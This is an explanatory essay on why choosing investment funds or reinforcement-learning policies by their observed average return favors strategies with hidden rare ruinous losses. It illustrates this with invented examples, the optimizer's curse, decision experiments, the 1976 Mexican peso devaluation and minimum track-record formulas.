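# Why choosing strategies by their observed average return favors those with rare ruinous losses

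## Averages, track records and rare large losses

People choosing among investment funds, trading strategies or trained computer programs usually average each candidate's past results, perhaps adjust the average for how much the results varied, and pick the candidate with the best figure. This works tolerably well when good and bad outcomes are both common, but badly when one candidate earns slightly more than its rivals in nearly every period and very rarely suffers an enormous loss, because a short record will probably not include that loss.

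Two invented funds show how a track record can mislead. The steady fund gains an average of 0.6% a month, with results scattered evenly around that figure, mostly within a percentage point. The crash-prone fund gains an average of 0.9% in ordinary months, with the same scatter, but in one month out of a hundred, at random, it loses half its money. If an investor looks at three years of monthly results, there is about a 70% chance that the crash-prone fund has not yet had a crash (0.99 multiplied by itself 36 times). In that case, $100 has typically grown to about $124 in the steady fund and $138 in the crash-prone fund, and the two funds look like similar businesses, with the crash-prone one slightly better managed. But the steady fund is better, because the crash-prone fund's average return with crashes included is only 0.39% a month (99% of 0.9%, less 1% of 50%).

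The 36 pairs of numbers are not enough to tell the funds apart. The investor would need a much longer record, knowledge of what the funds hold, or a stress test, which is an evaluation under deliberately chosen bad conditions.

### What a selector compares

A track record is the sequence of outcomes observed for one strategy before anyone chooses. In finance, the outcomes are period returns, the percentage gain or loss over a month or a year. The sample mean is the average of the observed outcomes, and the true mean is the average the same process would produce if it ran forever. For the crash-prone fund, the sample mean after three quiet years is about 0.9%, and the true mean is 0.39%.

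Selection means choosing one candidate out of several by comparing their records, which always involves inferring future performance from past performance. In his slides *Mutual Fund Performance Measures, Factor Models, and Fund Style and Selection*, the economist William Sharpe has the investor use past statistics, such as the mean and standard deviation of the last 36 months, to predict the same statistics for the next month. The standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. It is 1 percentage point for the steady fund. For the crash-prone fund, it is also about 1 point in the quiet record, but 5.2 points once the crash months are included.

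Sharpe also gave his name to the ratio that most fund investors use, the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate (what a safe government bill pays) divided by the standard deviation of returns. CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* calls it the industry standard for risk-adjusted return and warns that it can mislead when people misuse or manipulate it. Suppose the risk-free rate is 0.2% a month. The steady fund then has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.4. The crash-prone fund has a ratio of 0.7 over its quiet years, but its true value is about 0.04. Adjusting for risk therefore overstates the crash-prone fund by far more than the plain average does, because the standard deviation also comes from the record that missed the crash.

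Skew measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Cubing keeps the sign of each distance and gives large distances much more weight, so a symmetric distribution has a skew of zero, and one with many small gains and a few large losses has negative skew. The crash-prone fund has a skew of about −9. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, describes hedge-fund returns as asymmetric, highly skewed and more prone to extreme events than the bell-shaped normal distribution would predict. But skew computed from the 36 quiet months alone would be near zero, so it would not warn of a crash.

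Ruin here means a loss so large that the strategy cannot continue or its earlier gains disappear. Losing half the money counts as ruin in this example because it turns $138 into $69. A hidden ruin tail is a small probability of ruin in a strategy whose track record contains no such loss. The good-times premium is the extra return a risky strategy earns as long as the rare loss does not happen, which is 0.3 percentage points a month for the crash-prone fund.

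### The same choice in machine learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The trained agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The episode return is the total reward the agent collects in one run from start to finish, and it corresponds to a period return in finance. *Safety through Permissibility* (2024) writes it as a plain sum of the rewards at each step and reports its mean and standard deviation over five training runs. Every training run has a seed, a number that fixes its random choices. In *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026), the seed controls, among other things, the model's starting values and the order in which training samples arrive. Different seeds therefore give different policies, and *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes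 that the same method in the same environment can follow completely different learning curves when only the seed changes. A checkpoint is a copy of a model or policy saved at one point in its training.

Developers have to choose among many seeds and checkpoints. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), on agents that carry out tasks in a computer terminal, describes the common practice of evaluating checkpoints periodically and keeping the one with the highest success rate on a set of validation tasks. Such choices can rest on few episodes. The sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) freezes the policy and, by default, runs five episodes for each combination of test scenario and environment seed. With one scenario and five seeds, a policy that fails disastrously once in 200 episodes would complete all 25 episodes without such a failure 88% of the time.

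### The winner's curse when no strategy hides anything

Picking the strategy with the highest observed average leads to disappointment even when no candidate risks a rare large loss. Three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described the effect in 1971 in bids for oil leases, and economists later studied it. Thaler (1988) considers firms bidding for a tract whose value their experts must estimate. The firms with the highest estimates tend to bid the most, so the winner is often the firm whose experts were most optimistic. That firm may pay more than the tract is worth, or it may make a profit but find the tract worth less than its experts estimated. The second, milder outcome is the one that applies to selection in general, where the highest score tends to overstate the candidate's true quality because luck helped it win.

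For decisions outside auctions, Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the disappointment does not depend on any bias in the estimates. Every estimate can be right on average, and the chosen one will still be too high on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof in one line. Write $V$ for an estimate and $\mu$ for a true value, let $c$ be the option chosen because its estimate is highest, and let $b$ be the option that is truly best. Then

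$$V_c - \mu_c \;\ge\; V_c - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b.$$

The left inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than $b$, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than $c$. If the estimates are unbiased, the last expression averages zero, so the first expression, the overstatement of the chosen option's value, averages zero or more.

Lo imagined a group of funds whose managers have no skill, so that every fund's true Sharpe ratio is zero, and asked how high the best measured ratio would be. He assumed that the measured ratios are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one.

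| Number of unskilled funds | Expected Sharpe ratio of the best | Middle 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −1.96 to 1.96 |
| 5 | 1.16 | −0.06 to 2.57 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.51 to 2.80 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.20 to 3.14 |

With thirty funds, the winner will almost always look skilled, because its ratio falls below 1.2 in only one case in forty. These ratios apply to a single period's result for each fund, and averaging over four independent periods would halve them. In *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) prove the general version for machine-learning models that share one validation set. When the models are equally good and the noise is normal, the winner's overstatement per observation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. They also show that real differences between the models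 can only reduce the amount by which the top score is expected to exceed the best model's true mean.

Even with this kind of noise, choosing the option with the highest estimate works better than choosing at random. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values are equally spaced, with estimates whose noise has a standard deviation of one. When the spacing is also one, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice, but the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.54 on average. (The original article gave 0.22; Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the figure to an error in their simulation.) When the spacing is two, the best option is chosen 92% of the time and the average overstatement falls to 0.21.

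### When the noise favors one type of strategy

Any of Lo's thirty funds could have come first, and a different one would probably win if the period were rerun, because symmetric noise favors whichever candidate happens to be lucky. When only two candidates are compared, each with independent symmetric noise, the better one comes out ahead more than half the time, however short the record.

With rare losses, by contrast, luck favors the same type of strategy again and again. If the three years of the invented example were rerun, the crash-prone fund would have another quiet record about seven times in ten. Its sample mean is still unbiased, because averaged over every possible three-year record, including the 30% that contain a crash, it equals the true mean of 0.39%. But most records moderately overstate the fund's average return and a minority understate it by far more, so a selector with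 only one record probably has one that overstates it.

*The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (Taleb and Sandis, 2013) gives figures for how often a single outcome is better than the true mean when large losses are rare. The share is 69% and 84% for two versions of a mirror-image lognormal, a moderately skewed distribution, and above 90% for a mirror-image version of the "eighty-twenty" distribution, in which a few extreme outcomes dominate the total. The average of a track record also tends to be better than the true mean, but only while the record is short compared with the typical wait for a large loss. Taleb and Sandis write that companies with hidden risks tend to outperform others in small samples. They argue this from probability and illustrate it with IndyMac, a failed American mortgage lender, but do not survey companies.

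The same gap between the usual outcome and the average outcome appears in a story on Taleb's website, Fooled by Randomness. Someone is asked whether a market will end the month higher or lower and answers that higher is much more probable, but holds trades that pay if the market falls. The answer and the trades are consistent because the market will probably rise a little, but any fall would be much larger, so its average change is negative.

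Most of the usual defenses against the winner's curse do little here. More data reduces symmetric noise from the first extra month, but each further month without a crash only narrows the scatter around 0.9%, which is too high, and makes the investor more confident in that figure. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which combines each estimate with what the selector believed beforehand. This lowers inflated scores, but if the investor held the same belief about both funds and both records are equally noisy, it moves both scores toward the same value in the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. To rank the crash-prone fund lower, the investor must already suspect that it could suffer a loss that isn't in its record.

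Discarding extreme results can hide rare disasters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarter of training runs before averaging. This is a sensible way to keep an unusually lucky seed from distorting a comparison of algorithms, but it would also discard the one run in thirty that ended in disaster. Criteria that focus on the worst outcomes, such as CVaR (conditional value at risk, the average outcome in a stated worst fraction of cases), avoid this problem, though they too need some bad outcomes in the record.

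*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing among treatments tested in randomized experiments, separates two measures of the winner's curse: how far the winner's estimate lies above the winner's own true mean, and how far it lies from the best true mean available. For the crash-prone fund after a quiet record, these gaps are 0.51 and 0.30 percentage points a month. The difference, 0.21 points a month, is the return the investor gives up, on average, by holding the wrong fund. The two measures are equal among Lo's unskilled funds, where the investor ends up disappointed but could not have chosen a better fund.

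A strategy with a hidden risk of ruin can have a lower true mean than a sounder one and still rank above it by sample mean more often than not. This happens when the record is short enough relative to the rarity of the loss, and the strategy's extra return in good times is large enough relative to ordinary noise. These thresholds can be calculated, but it takes evidence to show whether real selectors work under such conditions. The cases come from finance and machine learning. Finance offers real money and real collapses, but only one run of history. In machine learning, an experimenter can run the same policy thousands of times and count the disasters.

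## A contest between a steady strategy and one that is rarely ruined

Without ordinary month-to-month noise, it is possible to calculate exactly how often a bad strategy looks better than a good one. Take two strategies, Steady and Risky. Steady earns 1 in every period. Risky earns 1.5 with probability 0.99 and loses 100 with probability 0.01, independently in each period, so its true mean is

$$0.99 \times 1.5 - 0.01 \times 100 = 0.485,$$

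less than half of Steady's. A selector who knew these odds and wanted the highest average would take Steady. The selector in this contest has only the two track records and takes the one with the higher sample mean.

Each loss replaces a gain of 1.5 with a loss of 100, a difference of 101.5. If Risky suffers $k$ losses in $n$ periods, its sample mean is therefore

$$1.5 - \frac{101.5\,k}{n}.$$

If Risky has no losses in 20 periods, its observed mean is 1.5 and it beats Steady. A single loss lowers that mean to −3.575, and Steady wins. The probability that Risky has no losses is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the selector picks the worse strategy about 82% of the time.

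### How the odds change with a longer record

| Periods observed | Losses Risky can suffer and still win | Chance that Risky wins |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 82% |
| 68 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 0 | 37% |
| 202 | 0 | 13% |
| 204 | 1 | 39% |
| 405 | 1 | 9% |
| 407 | 2 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 3% |

The chance of choosing wrongly falls steadily until the record reaches 203 periods, then triples at 204. Risky gains 0.5 on Steady in each good period, and a loss in place of a good period lowers its total by 101.5, which is 203 times as much. With one loss in the record, Risky therefore trails Steady before 203 periods, ties at 203, and narrowly wins at 204, where its sample mean is about 1.002 against Steady's 1. A smaller jump follows after 406 periods, when Risky can win despite two losses. A selector with 204 periods of data is thus slightly more likely to choose wrongly than one with 100.

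These rebounds are possible only if Risky can cover the loss and continue. If its only capital is its past gains, it needs 67 good periods to cover a loss of 100, and it has only about an even chance of reaching that number before its first loss.

### Why an unbiased average still misleads

Like the crash-prone fund's, Risky's sample mean is unbiased. Of all possible 20-period records for Risky, 81.8% contain no loss and average 1.5. Another 16.5% contain one loss and average −3.575, and 1.6% contain two and average −8.65. The remaining 0.1% have even lower averages. Weighting each average by its probability gives 0.485, the true mean, but the median record averages 1.5.

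Choosing between the two strategies at random gives an average true mean of 0.74, which is better than the 0.58 from choosing by the 20-period record, because the record selects Risky 82% of the time.

The median record overstates Risky's mean return for the first 68 periods. At 69 periods it contains one loss, and its mean drops from 1.5 to 0.03, well below the true value. The mean then rises, reaching the true value of 0.485 at 100 periods. Understating Risky's return in between doesn't affect the ranking, because Risky is the worse strategy.

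### Fifty candidates of each type

Selectors often shortlist from a large field. Suppose there are 50 Steady candidates and 50 Risky ones, and the selector keeps the ten with the best sample means after 20 periods. About 41 of the Risky candidates will have had no losses, and all of them will rank above every Steady candidate. A Steady candidate can reach the top ten only if at least 41 Risky candidates have suffered a loss. Typically about nine have, and the chance of 41 or more is less than one in a billion billion.

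Longer records help much less here than in the two-way contest. After 100 periods, any given Risky candidate loses to a Steady one 63% of the time, but about 18 of the 50 Risky candidates will still have clean records, and the top ten will all be Risky more than 99% of the time. Even after 1,000 periods, when Risky wins only 3% of two-way contests, a Risky candidate has the best record in the field about three times in four, because at least one of the 50 will probably have been lucky enough.

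These figures depend on the losses being independent. If all 50 Risky candidates held the same trade, they would crash together. After 20 periods, the shortlist would be all Risky 82% of the time and all Steady otherwise, and a single bad period would reveal the risk in all of them.

Kay (2003) writes in *A strategy for hedge funds and dangerous drivers* that he had wondered for years why so many organisations believed they were making money by trading securities, when they traded mostly with one another. His explanation was that they were collecting a stream of small profits with rare large losses, a pattern he named the Taleb distribution, and that many apparently successful traders had not yet suffered a large loss. In the invented field, about 41 of the 50 Risky candidates would report a profit of 30 after 20 periods, against 20 for each Steady one.

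Investors also tend to put more money into strategies with good records. Taleb and Sandis point out that the sums fund managers handle often grow explosively after a run of steady returns, so the eventual loss falls on a much larger stake. If investors double their stake in Risky after every 20 periods without a loss, they earn 30 in the first 20 periods and 60 in the next 20, and a loss in the third 20 costs them 400.

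### The conditions

In the contest, the two conditions are a good-times premium of 0.5 a period and a short record. Without the premium, Risky would not come out ahead even if it had no losses. With a loss probability of 1%, Risky wins more often than not only if the record is no longer than 68 periods. With a probability of 2%, the limit is 34.

Ordinary noise weakens the effect because it hides the premium too. Suppose each strategy's result in each period also includes a normally distributed error. If the error's standard deviation is 1, Risky wins 77% of 20-period contests instead of 82%. If it is 5, ten times the premium, Risky wins only 51%.

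Choosing Risky is a mistake only if its premium is too small to offset its losses. That is the case here, because a loss comes once in 100 periods and would have to come less than once in 203 for Risky to have the higher true mean. If the loss were 40 instead of 100, Risky's true mean would be 1.085, and choosing it would be right. A 20-period record without a loss is identical for both versions of Risky, so the selector has to learn the size and frequency of the loss from another source.

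### A lottery in the same field

Selection by observed average does not always favor negative skew. A third strategy, Lottery, loses 1 with probability 0.99 and gains 50 with probability 0.01. Its true mean is −0.49, the worst of the three. It wins nothing in 82% of 20-period records, but a single win brings its mean to (50 − 19)/20 = 1.55, just above the 1.5 of a Risky record with no losses.

If 50 Lotteries join the field, about nine will have won at least once after 20 periods. A selector who takes only the top candidate will almost certainly take a Lottery, and a top ten will consist mostly of Lotteries. In one-on-one comparisons, a Lottery usually loses to Steady and to Risky. It succeeds here only because the selector looks at the extreme top of a large field, where the size of a candidate's best results matters more than how often it does well.

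Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately use the same fact. They measure a policy by the expected reward of the best of its $k$ attempts at a task. One policy can score much higher on this measure than another with the same mean reward if it more often produces an exceptionally good attempt, so the researchers train policies to do that. On a code-optimization task, the best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times faster, while policies trained with two standard methods ended up copying the input. Choosing the luckiest attempt makes sense there because the user keeps the fast program. But an investor who chooses a Lottery that has already won doesn't receive its past prize, and loses an average of 0.49 a period from then on.

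The example is also sensitive to the number of periods. With 21 periods instead of 20, a single win gives a mean of only 1.43, so Lottery must win twice to beat a Risky record with no ruinous loss. With a larger prize, one win would be enough over more periods.

Repeated rounds of selection favor Risky again. Suppose the selector reviews the field every 20 periods and drops every candidate whose latest record failed to beat Steady's. Risky has a 67% chance of avoiding a loss through two reviews, while Lottery has a 3% chance of winning in both. Of the 50 candidates of each type, about 33 Risky ones and one or two Lotteries remain.

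This outcome depends on each review starting afresh. If the selector averaged all 40 periods, two wins at any time would again give a Lottery a mean of 1.55, and at least one of the 50 Lotteries would reach that mean about 96% of the time. So a selector who repeatedly drops poor recent performers will end up with strategies like Risky, while one who picks the best long-run average from a big enough field may end up with a Lottery.

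### Unseen tails and undervalued tails

Risky's rare ruinous losses are dangerous to the selector because it hasn't observed them. Given the true odds, the selector would compare Risky's average return of 0.485 with the steady strategy's 1 and choose correctly by the same criterion. Some bets, though, are dangerous even when the odds are known.

Consider a bet that multiplies wealth by 1.2 with probability 0.99 and by 0 otherwise. Its average return is 18.8% per round. If someone stakes everything on it every round, their average wealth after 100 rounds, taken over all possible histories, is about 30 million times the starting sum. But there is a 63% chance that they have nothing by then, and ruin is certain if the betting continues indefinitely. The chance of having any money left after 1,000 rounds is about 1 in 23,000.

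A longer record would not correct this choice, because it would only confirm that the average is high. The average gives too little weight to ruinous losses because it lets a few enormous fortunes make up for a large number of ruined bettors, and a single bettor cannot draw on the fortunes of the others. Betting a smaller share of one's wealth solves most of the problem. Someone who bets half their wealth each round gains 10% in a good round and loses half in a bad one, and their wealth still grows by about 9% a round in the long run.

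People seem to grasp this when the possibility of ruin is explicit. *Behavioral Biases and Nonadditive Dynamics in Risk Taking* (2019) reports a question in which people chose between losing half of everything they owned and tossing a coin to lose either all of it or nothing. The average loss is the same for both options. Of 67 people, 66 preferred to lose half, and some explained that it is easier to continue with half than to start over. The question was hypothetical, but the answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply compare averages.

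Better information about rare losses helps a selector who has not seen them, but a selector who knows about them and gives them too little weight needs a different criterion, such as long-run growth or the average of the worst outcomes. Both problems can affect the same strategy, so a selector who discovers its rare losses may still give them too little weight.

### Do people prefer rare disasters?

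Nassim Taleb, a former derivatives trader, argued in a 2004 article, *Bleed or Blowup?*, that real people, like the mechanical selector described so far, favor negatively skewed payoffs. Antti Ilmanen, who disagrees with him, summarizes the argument in AQR's *Do Financial Markets Reward Buying or Selling Insurance and Lottery Tickets?* (2013). On this account, investors dislike gradual bleeding (the small, regular cost of protection against a crash) even more than an occasional blowup, and they give too little weight to unlikely events. Protection would then be too cheap, and buying it would be profitable in the long run.

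Experiments published in the same year support part of this. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read a description of the outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabeled buttons on a screen, and each click showed them one outcome drawn from that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked before making one choice for real money. Each student faced three of the six problems, so each group gave 25 answers per problem.

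| Gamble | Alternative | Chose the gamble after a description | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for sure | 36% | 72% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |

The first row comes closest to the contest between Steady and Risky. The gamble is slightly worse on average (−3.2 against −3) but usually loses nothing, and twice as many students took it when they had to learn about it by sampling. In the second row, sampling turned students away from a gamble with a rare large prize, although it was slightly better on average than the sure gain. Neglecting rare events is not always a mistake, however. In the third row, sampling drew students toward the better option because they neglected its 20% chance of winning nothing.

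Hertwig and colleagues traced much of this to small samples. The median student made 15 draws per problem, about seven from each button, and an outcome with a 10% probability has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven draws. In the problem in the first row, 12 of the 25 students who sampled saw the loss less often than its probability implied. All 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. Across all the problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than expected.

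A second cause was that the students relied more on their recent draws. When the researchers split each student's draws in half, the later half predicted 75% of the final choices and the earlier half only 59%. A rare event is unlikely to be among the most recent draws, so people who rely on recent results will underrate it even if they have seen it before.

The groups were small and played for small sums, and "rare" meant a probability of up to 20%, far higher than that of Risky's loss. Still, the students judged strategies by a short run of outcomes, as the selector does. Their behavior can be explained without a liking for negative skew. If they had liked it for its own sake, they should also have been drawn to the first gamble when it was described to them.

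Le Mens, Olschewski and Spektor (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Frequent winners explain apparent skewness preferences in experience-based decisions*. In many experiments where people learn from experience, they tend to choose the negatively skewed option. The paper attributes this to a preference for whichever option wins most of the individual comparisons. Risky beats Steady in 99% of periods, so it is a frequent winner in this sense.

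### The evidence from lotteries

Plenty of evidence shows that people like the opposite kind of payoff. They buy state lottery tickets, which offer a very small chance of a large prize but lose money on average. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster, in *Salience and Skewness Preferences*, report as a general finding that people seek positively skewed risks and avoid negatively skewed ones, and argue that unlikely but outstanding payoffs attract attention. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (2020) proposes that natural selection produced this preference. In its model, a population grows faster with a sufficiently skewed gamble on a large prize than with the same average consumption received with certainty.

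Two large sets of real choices suggest that people favor positive skew, a small chance of a large gain. *Skewness Preferences* (2024) examines 4.45 million decisions in online poker between a safe option and a gamble with simple, known odds. The players strongly preferred positive skew, most of all the experienced and unsuccessful players. On Polymarket, where people trade claims on future events, *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that buyers of claims priced below 10 cents lose about a fifth of their money. Habitual buyers of these long shots lost 22% and everyone else lost 20%, so a small group of enthusiasts cannot account for the losses.

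Most of this evidence comes from situations in which the rare event is plain to see. Lottery players see the prize advertised, poker players know the odds, and Polymarket traders bet on a named event. In the Haifa experiments, similar people gave rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they had to discover them. The blog Macroresilience (2010), drawing on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, suggests a similar reconciliation, in which people overweight events they consider unlikely but possible and neglect those they treat as impossible. That seems roughly right. A selector who sees a clean record and no description of the risk is in the second situation, and is likely to neglect the risk even if they are fond of lottery tickets.

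Taleb and Ilmanen disagree completely about whether markets as a whole underprice crashes. Ilmanen (2012) surveyed the evidence and concluded that selling insurance against financial catastrophe earns positive returns in the long run, with sharp losses in bad times. In a letter responding to him, Taleb (2013) objected that lotteries and similar bets have known odds and a known maximum payoff, so they are little evidence about losses with no clear limit. He also argued that the available data cover far too short a period. An option that pays off only in an extreme market move can return 5,000 times its daily cost when the move happens, enough to cover about 20 years of daily purchases. An even more extreme option can return 230,000 times its daily cost. In his view, a few decades without such a move do not show that selling the option was safe.

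Ilmanen accepted that a calm period can mislead, and said the idea that people dislike steady small losses "rings true", especially for those who manage other people's money. But he cited studies that include the 1987 crash and still find deeply negative long-run returns for buyers of index options that protect against large falls. He added that a sample can also have too many disasters, and that the quarter century containing both 1987 and 2008 may be such a sample.

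Sellers of crash insurance resemble the version of Risky that loses 40 if Ilmanen is right, and the version that loses 100 if Taleb is right. In Ilmanen's view their higher average return is genuine, but he warns that the losses come when investors can least afford them, so anyone who looks only at the average will underestimate how much those losses matter. The studies Ilmanen cites support his view, but they cover few crashes, and the estimated return from selling insurance depends heavily on how many crashes the sample happens to include.

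## The Mexican peso and how long a record must be

Economists say a sample has a peso problem when it lacks a rare event that people had reason to expect. The name comes from the Mexican peso, which the government held at about 12.5 to the dollar from 1954 until August 31, 1976. In the last years of this peg, peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits, and peso futures in Chicago (contracts that fix today the price of pesos at a later date) sold for less than the official rate. Lenders and traders evidently thought the peso might fall. As long as the peg held, their forecasts kept missing in the same direction, and peso deposits kept returning more than dollar deposits.

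The interest gap and the futures discount carry much the same information. If peso deposits pay 5% more over a year and pesos for delivery in a year sell about 5% below today's price, nobody can profit by holding pesos and selling them forward. Lizondo (1983), in *Interest Differential and Covered Arbitrage*, examined how much transaction costs explain departures from this rule in Mexico. Blanco (1986), in *The Term Structure of the Futures Exchange Rates*, modeled three-, six- and nine-month peso futures under a fixed exchange rate, using Chicago prices from 1973 to 1981.

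### The end of the peg

Until early 1973, prices in Mexico rose about as fast as in the United States. Over the next three years, Mexican inflation ran about 9 percentage points a year higher than US inflation, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Recent Economic and Financial Developments in Mexico*, a file of Federal Reserve staff memos and telegrams. The current-account deficit, roughly what a country spends abroad beyond what it earns there, grew from $0.8 billion in 1972 to $4.1 billion in 1975. Heavy foreign borrowing still raised Mexico's official reserves every year, from $744 million at the end of 1970 to $1,533 million at the end of 1975, so someone who judged the peso's peg by those reserves would have thought it was getting safer. By the end of 1975, the country owed foreigners $20 billion or more.

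By April 1976 the risk was in the newspapers. A leaked World Bank staff report said that radical changes in policy, possibly including a devaluation, could not wait beyond 1977. The Wall Street Journal wrote that many people feared a devaluation at Easter, but none came. A Fed memo from the same month set out the arguments for and against devaluing. One argument for keeping the peg was that the rate had not changed for 22 years, so a change would shock the foreigners who held peso accounts.

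Also in early April, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the Bank of Mexico asked the Federal Reserve for all of a $360 million credit line. On August 31 the bank telegraphed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, that it would stop defending the peso's exchange rate at midnight. *Case* (2017), a teaching case on the episode, puts the new rate at 20.5 pesos to the dollar, so the peso lost about 39% of its dollar value.

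### How a correct forecast comes to look wrong

Economists usually credit the term "peso problem" to Milton Friedman, though its first use is uncertain. Krasker (1980), in *The ‘peso problem’ in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets*, brought it into the statistical literature. The standard test of a forward exchange market's efficiency compares each forward price with the exchange rate that follows and checks whether the differences average zero. Krasker argued that this test is not always valid when there is a small probability of a large change in the exchange rate. His example was the market between the German mark and the British pound during the German hyperinflation.

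Suppose, using invented numbers, that everyone knows the peso has a 1% chance each month of losing 39% of its value. The expected loss is 0.39% a month, so peso deposits must pay about 0.39% a month more than dollar deposits to attract anyone who cares only about the average. The peso depositor comes out 0.39% ahead in a month without a devaluation and about 38.6% behind in a month with one. Over a very long history, these gains and losses cancel out. In a sample that stops before the devaluation, the peso depositor is ahead by 0.39% every month, and the test rejects the market's pricing even though it reflected the odds exactly.

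In general, if a strategy gains $g$ in a quiet period and loses $L$ with probability $p$, its average in a sample without the loss exceeds the true average by

$$g - \left[(1-p)\,g - pL\right] = p\,(g+L).$$

This expression does not depend on sample length, so more quiet months do not reduce the bias. For a pegged currency, the wrong answer also becomes statistically significant very quickly, because the returns have hardly any ordinary noise.

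Economists have mostly used the peso problem to defend markets. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) explains that asset prices that allow for extreme outcomes can "make financial markets look flawed, even if they are not". *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior* models rational traders whose errors look predictable to an outsider. On this view, the traders were right about the peso, and the researcher misjudged them because the sample was too short.

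An investor who picks deposits by their past returns makes the same mistake as the researcher, but can lose money by it. In the invented example, the peso account is 15% ahead of the dollar account after three quiet years. A 39% devaluation then leaves it far behind. The depositor would have needed about 127 quiet months, more than ten years, to break even.

### How long before the loss shows up

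If a loss occurs independently in each period with probability $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ periods without one is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Chance of the loss in a month | Months needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 |
| 2% | 149 | 12 |
| 1% | 299 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 |

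By the same rule, an investor who has seen $n$ periods without a ruinous loss can rule out, with 95% confidence, only loss probabilities above roughly $3/n$ per period. Three years without a loss are compatible with a chance of up to 8% a month. Daily results would not shorten the wait. If a loss comes about once in 100 months, it takes about 25 years to have a 95% chance of seeing one, whether the investor receives 299 monthly figures or some 6,300 daily ones.

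Seeing the loss once may not be enough to prevent the wrong choice. Between Steady and Risky, a selector with 299 periods of data would still choose Risky about 20% of the time, because Risky can have the higher average return even with one loss in the record.

To estimate how often the loss happens takes far longer. Lo supposed that an investor wants to know the yearly probability $p$ of some rare event and simply counts how often it occurred in $T$ years. The standard error of that estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/T}$. If the true probability is 5% and the investor wants a standard error of one percentage point, then

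$$T = \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.01^2} = 475 \text{ years}.$$

Even after 475 years, the investor could say only that the probability probably lies within two percentage points of the estimate. The event would have happened about 24 times by then, and the same relative precision takes about that many occurrences for any rare event. If the yearly probability is 1%, that means 2,475 years.

Lo was criticizing Value at Risk, a common measure of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small stated probability, such as 5%. Analysts often avoid waiting for a long record by assuming that returns follow a normal distribution, which they can fit to a few years of ordinary results. This makes the estimate look much more precise, but its extreme losses are extrapolated from the assumed distribution rather than observed.

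### A minimum length that allows for skew

Investors usually want to know whether a good Sharpe ratio could be luck, and rarely try to estimate the probability of a crash. In *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, Bailey and López de Prado worked out how long a record must be to answer that question, given the shape of the return distribution. The shape matters because, as López de Prado (2017) explains in *The Sharp Razor*, the ordinary Sharpe ratio makes managers with negatively skewed returns look more skilled than they are.

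Their minimum track record length is

$$n_{\min} = 1 + \left[1 - \gamma_3 S + \frac{\gamma_4 - 1}{4}\,S^2\right]\left(\frac{z}{S - S^*}\right)^2.$$

Here $S$ is the observed Sharpe ratio per period, $S^*$ is the ratio the manager has to beat, and $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The skew is $\gamma_3$, and the kurtosis, $\gamma_4$, is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation. Kurtosis equals 3 for a normal distribution and is higher when extreme results are more common. The standard error of the measured ratio is the square root of the bracket divided by the square root of $n-1$, and the formula gives the $n$ at which $S$ is $z$ standard errors above $S^*$. Negative skew makes the bracket larger because a bad month both lowers the average and raises the standard deviation, so the ratio varies more from sample to sample.

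If a manager has an observed monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.3 and has to beat 0.1, the investor needs 72 months of results when returns are normal. With a skew of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, the investor needs 123 months, which is a little over ten years instead of six.

This is an improvement when the bad months are common enough to appear in the record. If they don't appear, the skew and kurtosis calculated from it are as wrong as the average. The two invented funds from the start show how large the error is when the investor wants only to be confident that each fund's ratio is above zero.

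| Record | Monthly Sharpe ratio | Skew | Kurtosis | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fund | 0.4 | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| Crash-prone fund, quiet years only | 0.7 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Crash-prone fund, true values | 0.037 | −9.3 | 91 | about 2,700 |

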